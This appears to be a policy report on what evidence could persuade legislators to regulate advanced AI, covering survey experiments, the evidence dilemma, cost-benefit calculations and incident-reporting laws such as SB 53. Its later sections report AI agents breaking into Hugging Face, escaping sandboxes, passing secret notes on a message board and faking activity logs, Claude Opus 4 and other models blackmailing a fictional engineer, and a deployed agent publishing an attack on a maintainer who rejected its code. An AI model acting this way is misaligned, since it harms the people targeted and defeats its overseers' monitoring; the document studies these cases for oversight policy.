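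Zelizer's briefings also worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. But the Brazilian officials accepted unwelcome results about as readily as welcome ones. The most likely explanation is that early-childhood programmes did not divide them ideologically the way private schools divide Danes.

Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, looked for ways to overcome this resistance. They described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures to American local officials and asked whether they wanted to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less interested, but the difference shrank when the researchers stressed that the policy had worked or that members of the officials' own party had adopted it. This fits the finding that state laws now spread largely between governments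 of the same party. It also suggests that a Republican legislator who doubts the dangers of AI may learn more from Senator Hawley than from more experiments.

### What legislators have told surveys about AI

In December 2021, shortly after their email experiment, the Schiffs invited the same population of state legislators to answer a survey about AI. Only 129 offices, about 2 per cent, responded, from 44 states. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all legislators, and people interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply.

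*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports that 65 per cent of those who answered thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. The parties mostly agreed that AI was risky but differed on how strict the rules should be.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
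|---|---:|---:|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |

Support also fell as the questions became more specific. Managing AI carefully, which does not commit a legislator to any particular law, was favoured by 96 per cent. Only 45 per cent would have supported a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

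Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials across the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. By the second survey, a majority of Republican officials had come to support government regulation of AI. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. The timing suggests that a widely used product can change opinions without a disaster, though the surveys can't show which of that year's events caused the shift.

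Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators handled actual bills. A 2019 Idaho bill originally would have required proof that the software courts use to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. A representative of the state's defence lawyers called bias in the software "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was already unfair. The sponsor dropped the requirement but kept another that opened the software's records to the public, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. As with SB 53 six years later, legislators were willing to require disclosure but not to restrict a technology on disputed evidence.

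In the survey, both parties ranked academics second among seven groups worth listening to on AI's social and ethical effects. The votes on two Colorado bills are consistent with that ranking. No academic testified on a 2021 bill about insurers' use of AI, and it passed on a party-line vote. Six academics supported a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. However, at least ten insurance associations had opposed the first bill or asked for major changes, while only two witnesses opposed the second, so the weaker opposition may have mattered more than the academics' support.

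### From a click to a law

Before supporting a bill, a legislator who clicks on a story about AI still has to believe it, think the proposed remedy would help, and decide that the bill is worth the trouble it will cause. A majority of colleagues then has to do the same. Stated beliefs are little better than clicks as a measure of support, because an official can sincerely think that a programme works and still refuse to fund it.

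Even winning a legislator's support may not change whether a bill becomes law. In a chamber of 100 members, a briefing that raises support by 5 percentage points adds five supporters. That would matter for a bill like SB 142, which passed its final Senate vote with the minimum number of votes required, but it would not have helped SB 1106, which passed the Senate unanimously and was then held in the suspense file.

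The experiments may also understate the effect of a famous incident. News of thalidomide and the profile of Robert Bork reached every member of Congress, along with reporters and voters, so members knew that others were watching them. An emailed story reaches one office and creates no such pressure. Researchers cannot easily study a national scandal in a randomised experiment, because every legislator hears about it and there is no control group.

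Researchers measure clicks partly because there are far more of them than votes. To reliably detect a rise in support from 50 to 55 per cent on a single bill, they would need about 1,600 legislators in each group, and no American chamber has even a third that many. Zelizer partly solved the problem by using 16 bills at once. Few legislatures consider 16 bills on catastrophic AI risk in a session. None of these experiments briefed legislators on that risk or demonstrated a dangerous AI system to them.

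## The dispute over acting before harm is proven

Experiments can show what evidence persuades legislators, but not how much they should require. Researchers, investors and lawyers have argued about that since at least 2024, when California debated SB 1047. Some want strong evidence before lawmakers impose costly rules on AI. Others reply that the evidence will stay poor until the law requires developers to supply it.

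### The evidence dilemma

The problem is usually called the "evidence dilemma", a term from a series of reports that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. The newest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes the dilemma as a problem of timing. AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench useless or even harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

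Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. In the year before the report, the length of the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete more than tripled, so a two-year study may describe models that nobody uses any more.

A United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that governments could miss their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This warning applies best to harms that arrive suddenly or can't be reversed, but it isn't true of every harm. California's breach-notification law was useful even though it passed after thieves had already stolen many people's identities.

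### Strong evidence before costly rules

Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law written without a clear understanding of the danger could do more harm than good.

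They did not define "highly committal", but they did not want governments to sit idle. They thought transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and suggested a registry of capable models and an early-warning system. They also proposed a blueprint matching particular discoveries, such as a dangerous new capability, to policy responses. The blueprint is a good idea because people who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does.

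All 17 and three new co-authors published a fuller version in July 2025 that no longer mentioned a high evidentiary standard. They recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and acknowledged that industries had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk. He accepted that new technology sometimes creates such a risk, as the internet did when it let worms spread between computers. But he thought AI had mostly produced false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since had little effect on security. Fortune (2024) reported his admission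 that, as an investor, he was biased and should not drive the debate.

A false alarm about a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one. Casado's claim that the marginal risks were still hypothetical is now out of date, because AI agents have since broken into other organisations' computers, which search engines do not do. Casado has also argued, on a podcast from his firm, a16z, that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Such a rule might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a developer's own test.

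In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers' accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but AI has no comparable theory. The extinction estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and a good record of forecasting elections does not show that someone can forecast extinction.

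Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difficulty of checking forecasts of rare events with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government cannot use such numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, because it owes the people who bear the burden an explanation they can examine.

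If nobody can estimate the risk, no confident estimate is justified, including a tiny one, and legislators have no basis for treating the risk as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

### Law that comes too early

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a broader case for restraint in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, with examples from the printing press to lifts and chatbots. He thinks that legislators cannot know enough to write good rules for a technology that is still changing, that large companies will shape those rules to suit themselves, and that agencies will be slow to update them. In his view, courts can instead apply old, general laws on fraud, negligence and contract.

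Some recent evidence supports the worry about large companies. Dickinson notes that after Mississippi required social media platforms to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and another small network, Mastodon, said it lacked the means to comply. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem by placing its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

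General law works less well against catastrophic risk. Negligence law mostly makes companies pay after someone is hurt, and few AI developers could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people. A victim also has to find out what happened. Australians learned that an agent had entered the Medicare portal only because OpenAI checked its own records and told them.

Kevin Frazier, a legal researcher at the University of Texas, prefers to let a technology spread and then correct the harms that people can prove. In *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, he praises the American approach to steamboats but admits that people were hurt. Congress considered a steamboat safety law in 1824, but the House felt unprepared to legislate "in its present state of information". When Congress acted in 1838, it targeted the engineers instead of the boilers that were exploding. By Frazier's account,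 14 years of preventable deaths followed.

Frazier tells this story to show that lawmakers should identify a harm precisely before they regulate it. The story is also a strong argument for collecting information early. Congress knew in 1824 that it lacked the facts, yet 14 years later it still chose the wrong target. If it had required steamboat owners to report explosions and their causes, it might have regulated boilers sooner.

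### Ignorance as a reason to regulate

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make that argument about AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They think the existing evidence is biased in ways that will lead legislators to overlook some dangers, though they do not object to using evidence.

Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes deceived and threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can check fairly easily whether a model makes openly hateful statements, but it is much harder to detect subtler prejudice in the words it associates with different groups. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before its crew was killed on the tenth.

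Industry money is another source of bias. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had worked for or taken money from big technology companies. They also complain that five of the 17 researchers who called for a high evidentiary standard had company ties that the 2024 statement did not disclose. The 2025 version listed such interests. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

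Bias can also exaggerate danger. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, which makes it easier for them to believe that AI could destroy the world. Legislators therefore can't correct for bias just by assuming that the true risk is higher than the evidence suggests. A duty to publish test results would help because outsiders could use them to challenge both alarming and reassuring claims.

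Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but is a reason to pass process rules now. They list 15 rules and institutions that would produce evidence, and found that by February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

They also explain why ordinary lawsuits may not produce the same information. Lawyers advise companies to be careful when writing about dangers, because an opponent can use the documents in court. A company that faces liability but has no duty to keep records therefore has a reason not to write down what its engineers find. This is a serious problem for Dickinson's proposal to rely on general law, because courts need those records to decide who was at fault.

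The two sides now disagree less than their slogans suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* supported transparency in principle but wanted more study of which companies and models to cover, while Casper and colleagues would start with an imperfect threshold. Researchers who contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agreed that reporting by frontier developers would greatly help their work. Scientists could take much longer to agree about the risks themselves. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for reaching such agreement and suggested that the field's largest conference create one.

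### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues warn that companies have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1953 a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published research and found that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The following year the main American cigarette companies ran newspaper advertisements saying there was no proof, and promised to pay for research. A 1969 memo from another manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, included the line "Doubt is our product".

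Oil companies did something similar. Exxon's scientists were warning managers about global warming by the late 1970s, and a 2023 study found that most of the company's own temperature projections had been accurate. Yet its executives spent years stressing the uncertainty in public. Both industries took advantage of the questions that science always leaves open. They could fund honest research on them and still mislead people about what scientists already knew.

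The effect of demanding proof depends on whether a product can be sold in the meantime. Cigarettes stayed on sale while scientists argued, and S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies by persistently demanding proof that it was safe. The law made Richardson-Merrell wait to sell the drug while she sought that proof.

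The comparison between tobacco and AI is weakest on what the companies knew. By the mid-1950s independent researchers had published strong evidence that smokers were dying of lung cancer, so the cigarette companies were denying a harm that had already happened. No AI company is known to be hiding evidence of a catastrophe, because none has occurred. AI developers also seem more willing to describe the danger of their products than the cigarette companies were. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

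The tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation are a better parallel for AI than its denial of harm. An AI company can admit that its product may be catastrophic and still oppose a particular law by arguing that it would help China or that the science is too young. Meta's unpublished experiment on people who stopped using Facebook is closer to the tobacco case than anything known about frontier models.

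Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations asking for more evidence and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. The quotations came from a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990, and Representative Zoe Lofgren and her colleagues. Their wording is similar, but people also ask for evidence when the danger is exaggerated, as it was with crime comics. A better test of good faith is whether the person asking for evidence supports measures that would produce it. The 17 researchers supported such measures. Casado called for thorough research on marginal risk, but his essay did not propose requiring developers to provide the data.

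### A break-even calculation

Casper and colleagues defend process rules partly by setting some unnecessary paperwork against the long list of dangers AI might pose, and call the cost "practically negligible". This comparison is too generous, because a reporting rule would prevent only a small part of that harm. A rule is worth passing if

**probability of the disaster × loss × share prevented > cost of the rule**

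The share prevented is the proportion by which the rule reduces the expected loss. The numbers below are invented. They assume a disaster that would cost $100 billion, except in the last column, which assumes one that would cost ten times as much.

| Rule | Cost | Share prevented | Break-even probability, $100 billion loss | Break-even probability, $1 trillion loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reporting | $10 million | 5% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
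| Licensing | $1 billion | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |

If the disaster were certain, the reporting rule would save $5 billion, 500 times its cost, so it breaks even if the disaster has a 1 in 500 chance of happening. The licensing rule would save $20 billion, but that is only 20 times its cost, so it breaks even at a 1 in 20 chance. Although the licensing rule would prevent four times as much harm, the disaster must be 25 times as likely to justify it.

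This is why disagreement about probabilities matters less for cheap rules. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecasting tournament in late 2022 in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting specialist at 0.38 per cent. Extinction is a different event from a $100 billion disaster, so those figures can't go directly into the table. But if two groups of legislators disagreed by that much about the invented disaster, both should still vote for only the reporting rule, not the licensing rule.

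The formula is easy to abuse. People can justify almost any rule by entering a large enough loss, however improbable the disaster, or reach the opposite result by adding the value of every medicine that licensing might delay. The share prevented is probably the hardest number to defend, since nobody has measured how much reporting reduces the risk from frontier models.

### Waiting to learn

Legislators can also wait, learn more and decide later, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose they think it equally likely that the $100 billion disaster has a 20 per cent probability over the next ten years and that it cannot happen at all. The average probability is 10 per cent, twice the level needed to justify the licensing rule. Passing the rule now would prevent $2 billion of expected losses at a cost of $1 billion, a net gain of $1 billion.

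Now suppose the legislature could learn from a year of reports which view is right. If the danger is real, it passes the licensing rule a year late. The rule then prevents $3.6 billion of expected losses instead of $4 billion, for a gain of $2.6 billion after its cost. If the danger is imaginary, the legislature doesn't pass the rule and saves its whole cost. The average gain is $1.3 billion, so waiting is better, even though the licensing rule already passes the break-even test. The reporting rule costs $10 million, which hardly changes the result.

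That result depends on when the harm might come and whether the legislature can undo the rule:

| Assumption | Average gain from licensing now | Average gain from waiting a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk spread evenly over ten years, companies pay the $1 billion at once | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Half the risk falls in the first year | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Risk and cost spread evenly, legislature repeals the rule if the danger is imaginary | $1.45 billion | $1.35 billion |

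Under the first set of assumptions, waiting is better if less than a quarter of the risk falls in the first year. If more does, the legislature should act before it knows the answer. The case for acting early is also stronger when the harm is irreversible. A country can recover from a $100 billion loss and then write a better law, but it may not get that chance if people permanently lose control of a powerful AI system.

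The last row is the most important for Dickinson's argument. If legislators can easily repeal a rule and recover most of its cost, they have much less reason to wait. His warnings about outdated rules and entrenched companies therefore matter more to the case for delay than his history of unfounded fears. A real year of reports would not settle the question so clearly. If legislators would learn nothing from the reports, waiting only leaves people unprotected for longer.

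### Whether reporting rules grow into heavier ones

A developer that finds a $10 million reporting rule acceptable might still oppose it for fear that it will lead to licensing. Casper and colleagues admit that rules do expand, but they argue that stricter ones would follow only if the reports persuaded policymakers to pass them, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information.

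Their reply is right in principle but assumes that legislators will read the reports well. The Danish councillors who misread figures about schools are a reason to doubt that. Regulators may also want more power whatever the reports contain. Frazier cites the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator that Congress created in 1887. The 1887 law required railroads to publish their rates, and later laws let the commission set them. Frazier blames this expansion for decades of confusion and undue industry influence. But the 1887 law also banned unreasonable rates, so the commission's power didn't grow from reporting requirements alone.

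Breach-notification laws are a better comparison, and they have grown much less. They still mainly require organizations to tell people about breaches, although California has since added a right to sue over some breaches.

The short history of AI rules offers mixed evidence. Just over a year after Newsom signed SB 53, California senators proposed a moratorium on AI that improves itself. But the break-ins that alarmed legislators became public because companies disclosed them, and SB 53 probably did not require those disclosures. The federal government intervened more forcefully, though Congress had passed no reporting law for it to build on. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, after directing Anthropic to restrict two of its models, the government asked OpenAI in 2026 to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model. A developer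 that defeats a reporting rule may therefore still face heavier controls.

The calculation can also include the risk that the reporting rule will grow into a stricter one. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it leads to a $1 billion licensing rule that prevents no loss, the reporting rule's expected cost rises from $10 million to $110 million, and its break-even probability from 0.2 to 2.2 per cent. If the licensing rule instead prevented a further 20 per cent of the loss, as in the first table, the break-even probability would be about 1.6 per cent. The cost is no longer negligible, but justifying the reporting rule still takes much less evidence than justifying licensing.

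Legislators can reduce that drawback by having the rule expire unless they vote to renew it, as Frazier recommends. Unlike Virginia's drone moratorium, a reporting rule would give them some evidence to consider before that vote.

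## Evidence on advanced AI risk that legislatures could accept

A reporting rule gives legislators useful evidence only if the reports address sceptics' objections. Five objections recur in debates over earlier technologies and AI, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Objection | Evidence that would answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody here was hurt | Incident reports that say where the victims live | Companies report only what the law covers |
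| The test was artificial | Cases from AI systems in ordinary use | Developers hold the logs |
| The source has an interest | Outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers | Companies control access |
| Older technology could do the same | Trials comparing people with and without AI | Results go out of date quickly |
| The rule would not have helped | The bill's text applied to past incidents, and forecasts that someone scores later | Nobody can observe what would have happened |

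### Incident reports that count local victims

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The public can also report them through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. A report need not say how many people the incident affected or where they live, although the ChoicePoint letters showed how much those facts matter to legislators.

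The public doesn't know how many reports the office had received by late 2026. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the office's first annual summary isn't due until 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. CalMatters pointed out that the office must combine the incidents and remove names, so readers will not learn which models were involved.

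The number may be very small. In August Jonathan Snow, an official from the office, told legislators that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. At the same hearing Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Snow's answer became more debatable later that month, when the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 requires developers to report deceptive models, except in tests designed to produce deception. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue that the exception doesn't apply. The state would still have to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

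If the January summary lists no incidents, legislators should not conclude that nothing happened. Newspapers have already described several break-ins that the summary could leave out.

The European Union's reporting duty is broader. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, sets the deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or rights. A company that follows the code may have to report a cybersecurity breach even if it injured nobody. It is too early to judge the results because the Commission could not fine these developers before August 2026.

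Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but adds that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state government now seems to agree. Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans in September after the break-ins, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency.

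If California rewrites the form, it should ask how many people and organisations were affected in each state. It should also ask about near misses, which are the only local evidence a legislature is likely to get before a catastrophe.

Regulators also need a way to check what companies tell them. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. It later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The car had recorded video that contradicted the report. An emergency office that receives a short statement about an AI agent has no similar record to check it against unless the office can demand the agent's logs.

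### What public databases miss

Legislators can already consult public collections such as the AI Incident Database, whose editors rely mostly on press reports. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. AI may have done more harm that year, but people also used it more, and more journalists wrote about it. The database doesn't record how many times people used AI safely, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from it.

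Reporters are also more likely to hear about a fake video of a celebrity than about a loan that an AI system wrongly refused. The bias is worse for accidents inside AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A count of disclosed failures would have made them look more dangerous than competitors that had disclosed nothing. A legislator can use a database to find cases and witnesses, but should not use it to compare companies or show a trend.

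### Evaluators inside AI companies

An outside evaluator with access to a company's records can answer the objections that a test was artificial and that the company had a reason to make the results look better. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left one another secret notes, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

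OpenAI limited the investigation to an 18-day period starting 26 June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it responded, Mission Local reports. Their findings are strong evidence of what the agents did, but are of little help to legislators in deciding whether OpenAI was careless, which matters a great deal for a bill on liability.

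In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

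These limits are defensible when a report would reveal an unfixed security flaw, but readers can't tell whether a redaction conceals such a flaw or just an embarrassment. SB 53 partly solves this problem for documents that developers publish themselves. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A legislature could apply the same rule to evaluators' reports and let a regulator read the unredacted versions.

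The arrangements are also voluntary, so a company could end one after an unwelcome report. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for outside evaluators. California has since enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Much will depend on who chooses the verifier, because a developer allowed to choose may pick a lenient one.

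### Who can safely speak up

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has kept from its evaluators, as Frances Haugen did with Facebook's internal research.

SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than its supporters wanted. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors and engineers on other teams who happen to see an alarming log. An older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but a developer's conduct can be dangerous without being illegal.

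SB 53 also protects employees who disclose a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues, but not those who disclose it to legislators. From January 2027, the attorney general must send legislators an anonymised annual summary, which is likely to be much less persuasive than a witness with documents. A better rule would cover contractors and all of a developer's staff, and would let them speak confidentially to a designated legislative committee.

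### Trials with a comparison group

Trials of marginal risk, which compare people using an AI model with people using only a search engine, can give very different results depending on what the researchers measure.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for people who had only the internet. That summer, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial that tested laboratory work instead. It gave 153 people with little experience up to eight weeks to complete harmless tasks resembling the steps for building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them.

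The laboratory trial is better evidence about what a novice could actually do, but it doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. To reliably detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the share who finish, researchers would need about 435 people in each group.

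The models were also from mid-2025, and developers had replaced them with far more capable ones by late 2026. Any single result, reassuring or alarming, will soon describe a model that few people use, so a legislature that relies on such trials should pay for a series of them using the same tasks. Members could then see whether the gap is growing.

### Testing the remedy

Legislators can test a proposed rule by applying its exact wording to past incidents. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack, because an auditor might not have noticed the software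 flaw the agents exploited.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise policymakers to identify the harm precisely, then find whoever is best placed to prevent it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was best placed because it controlled the test, and a rule for the businesses that buy its products would not have helped prevent the attack.

Forecasters can estimate a remedy's effect on harms that haven't happened yet. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when experts assumed that AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed safeguards on the models and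 compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These forecasts are opinions, but unlike most testimony, they include an estimate of how much a particular remedy might achieve.

The survey also shows why forecasters should register their predictions and let someone score them. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030, but a model had already reached it by the time the institute published the results.

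The Brier score, a common method for scoring forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a safety researcher gives an 80 per cent chance that an AI agent will break into a state agency's computers within a year, and an industry lobbyist gives 10 per cent.

| Outcome | Researcher's score | Lobbyist's score |
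|---|---:|---:|
| A break-in happens | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| No break-in happens | 0.64 | 0.01 |

A committee would learn little from scoring forecasts on one question, but after 50 it would know whose predictions had been more accurate. Scoring cannot make forecasts of extinction reliable, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave, and someone who predicts break-ins well may predict catastrophes poorly. Scoring works best for the less serious events that would probably come first.

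### Turning the blackmail test into evidence for a bill

Suppose a legislator wants to cite Anthropic's test, in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, as evidence for a bill on AI agents in offices. The finding would need five additions.

Some evidence of harmful behaviour by AI models has been replicated. In June 2025 Anthropic ran a similar blackmail scenario on 16 models from several developers and published its code. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and most of the other companies' models did so at least sometimes. Francesca Gomez, an AI safety researcher, then ran the scenario 66,600 times on ten models and found blackmail in 39 per cent of runs without safeguards. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one model or one team's tests. In a further version, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the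 situation was real, but in only 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

**A case from a deployed system.** In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular charting software, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent researched him and published a blog post attacking his character. It was trying to pressure someone who stood in its way, as Claude had done, but it didn't threaten to reveal a secret. The anonymous person running the agent later denied having told it to write the post, and a committee could not be sure whether that was true without full logs.

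A legislature could estimate how many blackmail cases to expect in its state each year by multiplying the number of agents with access to staff email by the chance that an agent will face such a conflict in a year, and then by the chance that it will respond with blackmail. With invented figures of 40,000 agents and one conflict a year per 2,000 agents, the state would have 20 conflicts a year. If agents resorted to blackmail in 5 per cent of them, there would be one case a year, and at the laboratory rate of 96 per cent there would be about 19. Nobody has measured how often the conflict occurs, so a legislature should ask companies to collect that figure.

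The rate of blackmail by AI agents with access to email can usefully be compared with the rate among human assistants with the same access, since an ordinary email filter can't blackmail anyone. Police and employers' records would give a rough estimate of the human rate, though many victims never report blackmail. If human assistants blackmailed people more often than agents did, the case for a special law on agents would be weak.

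A bill's remedy should fit the evidence behind it. Gomez also gave the models a way to raise concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, and blackmail fell from 39 per cent to about 1 per cent. A bill could require businesses to offer such a channel to any agent that sends email without human approval, and to keep its logs. Nobody has shown that the channel works outside the experiment, so the bill should fund a trial in real offices. The blackmail test would be weak evidence for a ban on training large models, because a smaller model with access to the same inbox might also resort to blackmail.

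With all five, the legislator would have a reasonable case for a modest bill. The missing exposure figure is the most serious gap, and a sceptical colleague would be right to ask about it.

### How good evidence goes bad

Supporters of regulation can weaken their case by overstating a result, as Senator Hawley did with Facebook's research on teenage girls. An opponent who finds one exaggeration in a briefing has an excuse to ignore the rest, so the briefing should state how many times each test was run and under what conditions.

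Researchers can also mislead people without saying anything false. If a model misbehaves in only 1 in 100 situations, a team that tries 200 will have about two alarming videos to show a committee. Researchers should register the design before the test and also publish the cases in which the model behaved well. A demonstration would be more convincing if a sceptical committee member chose the situation at the hearing.

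Some evidence is too dangerous to publish in full. Legislators could learn from the MIT exercise on pandemics without seeing the chatbots' guidance. Researchers can publish success rates and let officials with security clearance check the details. But the published evidence must justify the law by itself, because a court may set classified evidence aside, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case.

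Companies may respond to a disclosure duty by looking less carefully for incidents. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid reporting incidents by not searching its logs. A law should therefore require developers to keep logs and search them regularly, and should penalize missing records more heavily than incidents found in the logs.

American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI developers would produce more reports of near misses, though legislators might not want to excuse a company that had ignored earlier warnings.

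### Which advice rests on evidence about legislators

Researchers have tested only some of this advice on officials, and none of it with evidence of catastrophic AI risk.

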